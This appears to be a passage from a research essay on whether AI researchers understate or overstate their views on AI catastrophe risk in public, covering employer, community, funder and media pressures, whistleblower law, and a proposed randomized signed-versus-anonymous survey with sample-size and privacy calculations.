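Much of the first-hand evidence about employers comes from an online argument in 2025. It followed an essay in which Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau urged people who work at AI companies but would prefer a ban on building AGI to say so publicly. Buteau included a dialogue, based on many private conversations, in which a friend refuses, first because they would lose face with colleagues and then because they might lose their job. But Buteau wrote both parts, so the dialogue shows how one frustrated campaigner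 remembers such conversations.

Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models, was among those who replied. He declined to call for a ban, mainly because he thought it was unlikely to happen and didn't think current approaches to safety were doomed. Those reasons reflect disagreement, and he asked readers to consider that explanation before assuming that his employer had corrupted him. But he also expected that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company.

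Nanda then described how he thought large companies generally handle the media. They let employees appear on podcasts or talk to journalists if they trust them not to cause a damaging headline, and their communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. An employee who causes trouble would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might lose their job only after repeatedly ignoring instructions. Technical language helps, because "self-exfiltration" makes a less striking headline than "escaping the data centre". Nanda used selective emphasis in his own interviews. He tried to say only true things but avoided some topics, and he was sorry that listeners might take what he said for his full opinion.

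He worried less about dismissal than about senior managers coming to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers". Social reference theory applies here because the harm would fall on a whole group. Nate Soares answered that a researcher should be able to mention in passing that stopping would be better, and that anyone whose company forbade this should consider leaving.

Other participants' accounts varied by company. One who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, which was worse at OpenAI. In hindsight, this person often couldn't identify anything specific to fear, and had felt afraid even when they hardly cared about keeping the job. An Anthropic employee thought a decades-long global moratorium would be much better than the present course and regularly said such things at work with little social penalty, but didn't expect the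 same to be true at other companies. An OpenAI employee who was happy to be speeding up AI development told this mostly worried audience that the chance of superintelligent AI killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was "tiny".

These accounts come from people willing to post on a forum, so they probably leave out those most afraid to speak. Readers there sympathise with someone who admits to being more worried than they sound at work, but might think less of someone who admits to exaggerating their worry. This could partly explain why more of the stories are about understatement.

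### Contracts, shares and whistleblower law

OpenAI once gave departing employees a financial reason not to criticize it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it, which put nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage and released many former employees from such agreements. One commenter in touch with about half a dozen of them reported that all of those had been released. There may have been exceptions where the agreement bound both sides, and another commenter pointed out that people still under an agreement might not be able to say so.

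An agreement like this can silence a former employee who thinks the company is reckless, but it doesn't affect one who thinks the danger is small, unless they want to accuse the company of hype. It doesn't require anyone to praise the company's safety record, so its effect would show up as missing statements.

Current employees may also learn from what happens to others. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Her coworkers can't tell which account is true, but they may become more cautious anyway.

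California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, protects some people who report dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who can report what:

| Who | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, including a company's misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Government agencies, or people in the company with authority over them or the problem |
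| Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over them or the problem |

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give the employees in the second row an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

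Nobody yet knows how many employees count as responsible for such risks. A court might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an amendment removed contractors from the bill, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models. The state can fine an employer $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". An employee who sues could win more.

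SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, podcast hosts or survey researchers. It might therefore make an employee more willing to warn the attorney general without making them more candid at a conference. It also protects employees who are worried about AI risk more than those who aren't. Someone who thinks their company exaggerates the danger could perhaps report its statements as misleading, but the law exempts company statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

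Federal law offers less protection, because the usual safeguards for private employees cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and building a dangerous model may not be illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not it breaks a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Ioanes (2026) reports in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that senators were still fighting over other parts of that bill in mid-November.

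### When the employer's preferred answer changes

These accounts mostly assume that AI companies want their staff to say less about the danger, which was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, according to Futurism. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao were among the signers of the July letter on pacing AI, as thezvi notes. In September, Pachocki warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

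An employee of these companies can now call the danger grave and be repeating what the boss has said, but criticising the company itself may still be risky. The day after Pachocki's warning, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence because it considered itself the only responsible developer. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised Coxon for giving up shares in the company, which was about to go public. Employees who keep their shares have a financial reason not to alarm investors, whatever their managers want them to say.

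If a company's leaders now prefer a moderately worried answer, they could lead both their more worried and their less worried staff to move towards it. Suppose three employees privately put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 30%, and their chief executive has said 14%. If each moves halfway towards that figure in public, they will say 8%, 12% and 22%.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unworried employee | 2% | 8% |
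| Moderately worried employee | 10% | 12% |
| Very worried employee | 30% | 22% |
| Average | 14% | 14% |
| Difference between highest and lowest | 28 points | 14 points |

All three have misstated their views, but the average public answer is the same as the average anonymous one. An investigator would notice the pressure only by comparing how widely the answers are spread in public and in private.

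### The AI safety community

People who work on AI safety often share friends, housemates and online forums as well as a profession, so disapproval from the community can be personal. Some of its members openly want to pressure colleagues to sound more alarmed. In their essay, Bagiński and Buteau proposed praising people who join AI companies but publicly oppose the race to build AGI, and being "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who join without speaking out. In the dialogue, Buteau tells the friend that staying silent feels like a betrayal.

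Bagiński and Buteau wanted people to state only what they already believed. But they can't see what anyone believes, so an employee who sincerely opposes a ban might meet the same suspicion as one who secretly wants it. When one reader called the proposal a threat, an author replied that it was more like the dirty looks and bad reputation someone gets for taking all the pizza at a conference. Under social reference theory, these are social penalties whether or not they count as a threat.

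Participants also disagreed about whether such pressure could make people exaggerate. One didn't want anyone to feel pushed into statements more extreme than their views, but thought the community was far from that. Another answered that this was only because the proposed norm didn't exist yet, and that people would start making extreme statements once it did. Nobody in the exchange said they had overstated their estimate.

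Other members of the community value restraint. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi calls the 2023 open letter for a pause a mistake, and describes most people in the wider campaign as "extraordinarily restrained". thezvi also thinks restraint can go too far, and criticises Amodei for writing about "autonomy" rather than "AI takeover". A participant in the 2025 argument who had signed the pause letter had come to think it premature, fearing that early calls for a pause would look like crying wolf and use up political support that a later call might need.

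Someone who holds back for this reason may be protecting a cause rather than their own reputation, as Nanda was protecting the influence of safety researchers. An unworried newcomer could feel pressure from the same community to sound more worried, and a member who privately thinks catastrophe is almost certain could feel pressure to sound calmer.

### Funders

A funder knows who has applied for a grant and can turn them down, so it can influence what researchers say. What it wants to hear depends on why it gives money. An organisation that exists to prevent extinction has little reason to fund someone who thinks extinction is impossible, while a company that sponsors university research may prefer that researchers not say its products could end civilisation.

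The evidence that funders shape opinions is indirect. It is mainly AE Studio's finding that effective altruists' mistaken guesses about their movement matched its large funders' spending. Katja Grace's point that money for existential risk research is easy to find counts against the idea that funders shape opinions.

Funders can also overlap with other audiences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo says Anthropic has, in effect, become the cultural and financial centre of effective altruism. If that is right, a safety researcher in the movement might see Anthropic as a possible employer, a source of donations and the place where many friends work. It would be hard to tell which of these made the researcher careful about criticising the company. Such an audience might also welcome a high estimate of the risk but dislike a call for Anthropic to stop, so the same researcher could exaggerate the risk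 and hide the opinion that Anthropic should stop.

### Academic peers

Academics depend on colleagues for jobs, promotion and invitations, and some prominent ones are scornful of the idea that AI could cause extinction. Yann LeCun's comparison with an apocalyptic cult could discourage a student who hoped to work with him from raising the subject. But stigma, which would mean that colleagues think less of a person for raising it, is different from disagreement. The Internet Governance Project (2026), for example, rejects the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI system, and argues that a pause couldn't work because every government and every firm in the industry would have to obey it. A researcher can lose that argument without damage to their reputation or career. Neither LeCun's remark nor the project's criticism shows that anyone has lost a job for raising the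 subject.

Some evidence points against a general stigma. The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 knew, on average, that most of their colleagues (58%) considered understanding AGI and its risks a significant priority. A researcher who thinks that most colleagues approve of a subject has less reason to hide an interest in it. Soares pointed out that a Nobel laureate and winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, now speak publicly about the danger.

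Even so, a young academic may need the approval of all five people on a hiring committee, so the field's average view may be the wrong thing to look at. If 42% of possible members disapproved of the subject and a university picked five at random, the chance that none of them disapproved would be 0.58⁵, or about 7%. Most of those who disapprove would presumably still judge a candidate fairly, but the candidate can't know that. The psychology professors in Clark and colleagues' study were afraid even though most of their colleagues were tolerant.

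The same calculation applies to an unworried academic who wants a job at an AI safety institute. The hiring committee probably thinks the danger is serious, and may take a low estimate of the risk as a sign that the applicant does not know the field.

### Press and policymakers

Journalists give striking statements attention, but also ask for proof. The Fortune commentary on Coxon's resignation criticized the warning for lacking detail, and mentioned critics who thought it had done more harm than good. Confidentiality agreements can make this criticism hard to answer, because an employee may have promised not to reveal the evidence that would make a warning credible. A worried employee who can't share details might decide to say nothing.

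Officials can misread researchers' silence. One participant in the 2025 argument had heard from several elected officials who found it telling that people at AI companies warned of danger but didn't ask governments to stop them. Another participant said that politicians who hear about the risk of extinction want to know whether experts support stopping. Nanda doubted that a few more statements from safety staff would change much, since officials would still see experts disagreeing.

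Officials' preferences are also changing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and reports that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Researchers who worried a few years ago that warning about AI risk would make them look like cranks in Washington have less reason to worry now. Those who think the danger is exaggerated may find fewer sympathetic officials than before.

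### One average for several audiences

Because these audiences want different things, the gap for the whole field depends on how many respondents face each one:

overall gap = the sum, over all groups, of share of the sample × gap within the group

Suppose speaking publicly lowers the average risk estimate by 6 points among company staff and 2 points among academics, but raises it by 6 points among people at safety organisations.

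| | Company staff | Academics | Safety organisations | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap within the group | −6 | −2 | +6 | |
| Sample A | 40% | 30% | 30% | −1.2 points |
| Sample B | 20% | 30% | 50% | +1.2 points |

An investigator with the first sample would conclude that researchers slightly understate the risk in public, while an investigator with the second would conclude that they slightly overstate it. Both would miss gaps five times as large, and they would disagree only because they had recruited different people.

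Dividing respondents by workplace helps, but one person can also face several audiences. An Anthropic employee might put the risk from AI at 10% when talking to a journalist, 15% at a company meeting and 25% at a party full of safety researchers. An investigator studying what researchers say in public therefore has to specify who is listening.

### Anonymous to whom?

People who fill in the same anonymous form may have different audiences in mind. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a large opinion survey in Africa, had very different ideas about who was sponsoring it. AI safety is a small field, so respondents are likely to know the investigator by reputation and perhaps personally.

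Suppose a well-known campaigner against AI runs an anonymous survey. A safety researcher who privately puts the risk at 10% says 15% in public because their community, which includes the campaigner, expects alarm. The researcher may suspect that their job title and writing style will identify them, or may want to be helpful. If they put 14% on the form, their public estimate will be 1 point above their anonymous one, when it should be 5 points above. An AI company's survey of its own staff could understate conformity in the other direction. An employee who privately believes 10% but says 5% in public might put 6% on the company's form, making their public estimate 1 point below their anonymous one instead of 5.

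Even a perfectly anonymous survey reveals the total. If nine members of a ten-person safety team say that their company should stop training new models, a manager who sees the result knows that any given member probably said so. The manager may also see the whole team as troublemakers, as Nanda feared. A respondent who wants to protect the team could therefore understate their worry even if they don't fear for themselves. A respondent who wants the published figure to alarm the government could exaggerate their worry, knowing that nobody will trace the answer.

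## What study would measure the gap among AI researchers?

An investigator could measure the gap by asking one sample of AI researchers the same questions and randomly assigning each researcher to answer anonymously or by name. Dividing researchers at random isn't hard. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts randomly split the authors at two leading conferences between itself and another survey team before contacting anyone.

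The population could be everyone who published in the past year at the six venues that AI Impacts used in 2023. This leaves out company staff who don't publish, but anyone can check the list, and AI Impacts found working contact details for about 20,000 people. An outside host, such as a polling company with no stake in AI, would send the invitations. Respondents would fall into six groups of about 390:

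| Group | What respondents learn before they answer |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nobody, including the host, can link your answers to you |
| Confidential | The host can link your answers to you but promises not to tell |
| Signed (four groups) | The host will publish your answers with your name and email them to one readership: heads of AI companies, senior academics, AI safety researchers, or journalists and officials |

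Anyone can read a published answer, so the four signed groups differ mainly in which readers respondents have in mind. The study includes a confidential group because most existing surveys offered that level of protection. If its answers match those of the anonymous group, keeping track of who replied probably had little effect on the answers in those surveys.

The host should assign people to groups separately within each type of employer, so that every group has the same mix of employers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. If chance put more academics in the signed group, this difference could look like an effect of signing.

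### The questions

All six groups would see identical wording. One question could be whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a figure that high in 2023, depending on the question, so signed answers could move in either direction. Another could be whether to slow frontier AI development, which more than half of researchers favoured in a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. A third would be whether respondents trust their own employer to handle the danger, since criticising an employer may be riskier than giving a high estimate. A harmless question about conference reviewing would show whether people answer more carefully under their own names. Braghieri checked for this in the same way.

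Respondents would then predict what share of the anonymous group and of the signed group will answer "yes" to each question. The host would never publish these predictions with names.

Investigators have to report respondents' predictions of how others will answer separately from respondents' own beliefs. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of a standing panel of AI experts, the panel's report first presented one result as an ordinary probability. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose a particular scenario, and the organisers corrected the wording.

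### Counting people who refuse to sign

Some people will close the form when they learn that their name will appear. Leaving them out would spoil the comparison, because quitting is one way people respond to being named. Suppose 400 people in each group start the form, half of them are worried about AI risk, and everyone who answers is honest.

| | Anonymous | Signed: both sides hold back | Signed: worried people hold back | Signed: unworried people hold back |
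|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes, at least 10%" | 200 | 160 | 120 | 200 |
| Say "no" | 200 | 160 | 200 | 120 |
| Give no answer | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| "Yes" among those who answer | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

An investigator who looked only at completed forms would find no gap in the second column, even though a fifth of the researchers had not answered. In the last two columns, the investigator would find a gap of 12.5 points and might accuse people of misstating their views. The remedy is to report "yes", "no" and "no answer" as shares of everyone assigned. Signing has made the group sound less worried only if the share answering "yes" falls by more than the share answering "no".

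Ordinary drop-out should be low enough for refusals to stand out. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 95% of respondents finished, though only 73% did the year before.

People who never open the form are harder to count. AI Impacts kept its 2023 invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI wouldn't be more likely to reply. An investigator can copy this, but can't ethically hide the chance that respondents will be asked for their names. The researchers most afraid of being named may therefore not join any of the six groups, in which case the study would understate the effect of exposure.

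The investigator could avoid this by assigning people to groups before inviting them and mentioning signing only to those assigned to sign. The analysis would then have to include everyone invited, not only those who respond. With a 15% response rate, a 10-point gap among respondents shrinks to 1.5 points among invitees (7.5% against 6%). Detecting it takes about 4,400 invitations per group, which is feasible for two groups but not for six.

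### How many researchers it would take

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares saying "yes". For 55% and 45%, this gives 7.85 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390. A 5-point gap would take almost 1,600 per group. If respondents also state their probability of catastrophe as a number, and the answers vary as much as they did in 2023, 390 per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 4.6 percentage points between the averages.

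A list experiment would instead test whether people hide their views even on the anonymous form. Blair and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference between a list and a direct question takes about 2,600 respondents. The last two columns below use AI Impacts' 15% response rate and the 4% of invited researchers who completed the London survey.

| Comparison | Respondents | Invitations at 15% | Invitations at 4% |
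|---|---|---|---|
| One signed group and one anonymous group | 780 | 5,200 | 19,500 |
| All six groups | 2,340 | 15,600 | 58,500 |
| List experiment and direct question | 2,600 | 17,300 | 65,000 |

The six-group study is feasible if it gets as many replies as AI Impacts did (2,778), but it would leave too few people for a list experiment. Naming one main comparison in advance would also be wise, because testing each of the four signed groups separately against the anonymous one raises the chance of a false positive. Pooling the signed groups gives 1,560 respondents to compare with 390 anonymous ones, which is enough to detect a gap of about 8 points.

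Testing whether the gap differs between types of employer requires more people. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gap among company staff and the gap among academics would require about 780 people in each of four groups (signed and anonymous, company and academic). If signing lowers company answers by 10 points and raises academic ones by 10, the difference is 20 points, and about 200 people per group would be enough.

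A single laboratory has far too few researchers for a list experiment. The table shows the smallest difference that each method would probably detect in a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers.

| Respondents | Signed and anonymous, direct question | List and direct question |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (15% reply) | 23 points | 41 points |
| 500 (half reply) | 13 points | 23 points |
| 1,000 (everyone replies) | 9 points | 16 points |

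Even if every researcher took part, a list experiment would miss most biases of the size that past studies have found. A double list experiment would help, but with 150 respondents it could still detect only biases of about 30 points or more.

### Keeping the anonymous group anonymous

Job details can identify people in an anonymous survey. If the form offers eight employers, four ranks, ten countries and five bands of experience, there are 1,600 possible combinations. If each of 390 respondents were equally likely to have any combination, about 78% would be the only person with theirs, and a colleague who knew that one of them had taken part could identify that person's answers. Asking only for three types of employer and two levels of experience would leave an average of 65 people in each combination.

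The host can also give a single shared link to everyone in the anonymous group who has the same type of employer. It would know how many people it had assigned and how many forms came back, but not whose they were. A $50 reward also leaves a record, so respondents could claim it on a separate page with a shared code word.

Differential privacy protects the published totals. The host adds a small random number to each total before releasing it. The noise is set so that no one person's answer can change the probability of any published result by more than a fixed factor. With a common form of this noise and a factor of 2.7, the typical error is about 1.4 people. That is less than half a percentage point in a group of 390 but 14 points in a team of ten, so the published figure reveals little about the team. Each extra breakdown weakens the protection, and the noise doesn't stop the host from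 reading the original forms.

Respondents may not believe any of this. Like the Afrobarometer interviews that Blair and colleagues examined, the form could end by asking respondents who they think is behind the study. The answers would show how many suspected their employer, a campaign group or a government. Respondents could also inspect the host's code, which would reassure some of them.

### Employers and coordination

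A company might forbid its staff to publish signed answers, in which case they would have to decline whether or not they agreed with their colleagues. The form should let people who decline say whether their employer's rules were the reason, though some will find that easier than admitting fear. Asking companies for permission beforehand would establish whether staff may sign, but it would also give managers time to tell them what to say. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is a partial model, since its signers' comments carry a notice that they are personal views. But senior executives also signed that letter, and companies may be less willing to let staff say publicly whether they trust their employer.

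Colleagues may also compare forms or agree on what to say. Worried researchers could urge one another to give high numbers, and unworried ones could urge low ones. This is more likely if the survey looks like part of a campaign. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, calls for a survey of researchers at leading laboratories, followed by a conditional pledge to walk out, with the aim of pausing AI development. Respondents might treat such a survey as a vote.

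Keeping the survey open for only a few days would give respondents less time to organise. The host could also assign whole teams to the same group, so that people who share an office see the same form. This would make the estimates less precise, because teammates tend to think alike. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' answers, each group would need about 550 people instead of 390.

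### What each result would mean

People can explain almost any result after seeing it, so the investigator should publish in advance how each possible result would be interpreted. Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). This suggests that researchers would give lower risk estimates in signed answers than in anonymous ones. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that some senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. They may have been candid, but when leading colleagues sound the alarm, others may feel pressure to join in, which could make signed estimates higher than anonymous ones.

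| Result | Main interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | Little compliance on these questions | Disbelief in the promise of anonymity, or opposite gaps that cancel out |
| Signed answers lower | Researchers understate their worry in public | Company rules, tact, or anonymous respondents exaggerating to alarm governments |
| Signed answers higher | Researchers overstate their worry in public | Signers hoping to influence policy, or anonymous respondents playing down the danger to prevent regulation |
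| Lower at some employers, higher at others | Pressure depends on the workplace, and the overall average is misleading | Different company rules, or chance in small groups |
| Accurate predictions of the anonymous answers | Researchers know what colleagues will say in private, so misjudging them doesn't explain any gap | Lucky guesses near 50% |
| Predictions of the anonymous answers that match the signed ones instead | If there is a gap, researchers take one another's public statements at face value | Guesses that drift towards the middle |

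The study also needs a definition of "no gap", because even if the pooled signed group and the anonymous group gave exactly the same answers, the 95% interval would run from about −5.5 to +5.5 points. The investigator could commit to reporting "no gap larger than 10 points" if the whole interval falls between −10 and +10 points, and "unclear" if it includes both zero and a gap of 10 points.

Questions that divide the field evenly are good for detecting gaps in either direction but bad for testing predictions, because uninformed guesses also tend towards 50%. So at least one question should cover a subject on which earlier surveys found a lopsided result.

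### What one survey would miss

Random assignment changes only who can see an answer, not what happened to the respondent before the survey. The study would therefore miss views respondents had already absorbed, selective hiring, withheld evidence and selective emphasis. Giving a survey answer that a stranger will publish also differs somewhat from speaking in front of one's boss.

Repeating the survey would help show whether researchers absorb their colleagues' views. An investigator could question doctoral students before they take their first jobs and again each year afterwards. If those who join laboratories where worry about AI risk is common become more worried in their anonymous answers, and those who join laboratories where it is rare become less worried, their colleagues have probably influenced them. Different starting views can't explain the change, though people may choose colleagues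 whose views they were already moving towards.

Following the same people also requires fewer respondents. If a person's estimates in two successive years have a correlation of 0.7, about 100 people are enough to detect an average change of 5 percentage points, compared with about 330 per year if each year's sample is new. But linking a person's answers over time weakens their anonymity. Respondents could create a code from facts only they know, such as the name of a first pet, though some will forget what they wrote.

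Such a panel could show that newcomers move towards their colleagues' views, but not whether they have good reasons to, such as test results that outsiders never see. Asking newcomers what persuaded them and showing the same evidence to researchers elsewhere would help separate the effect of the evidence from the influence of colleagues.
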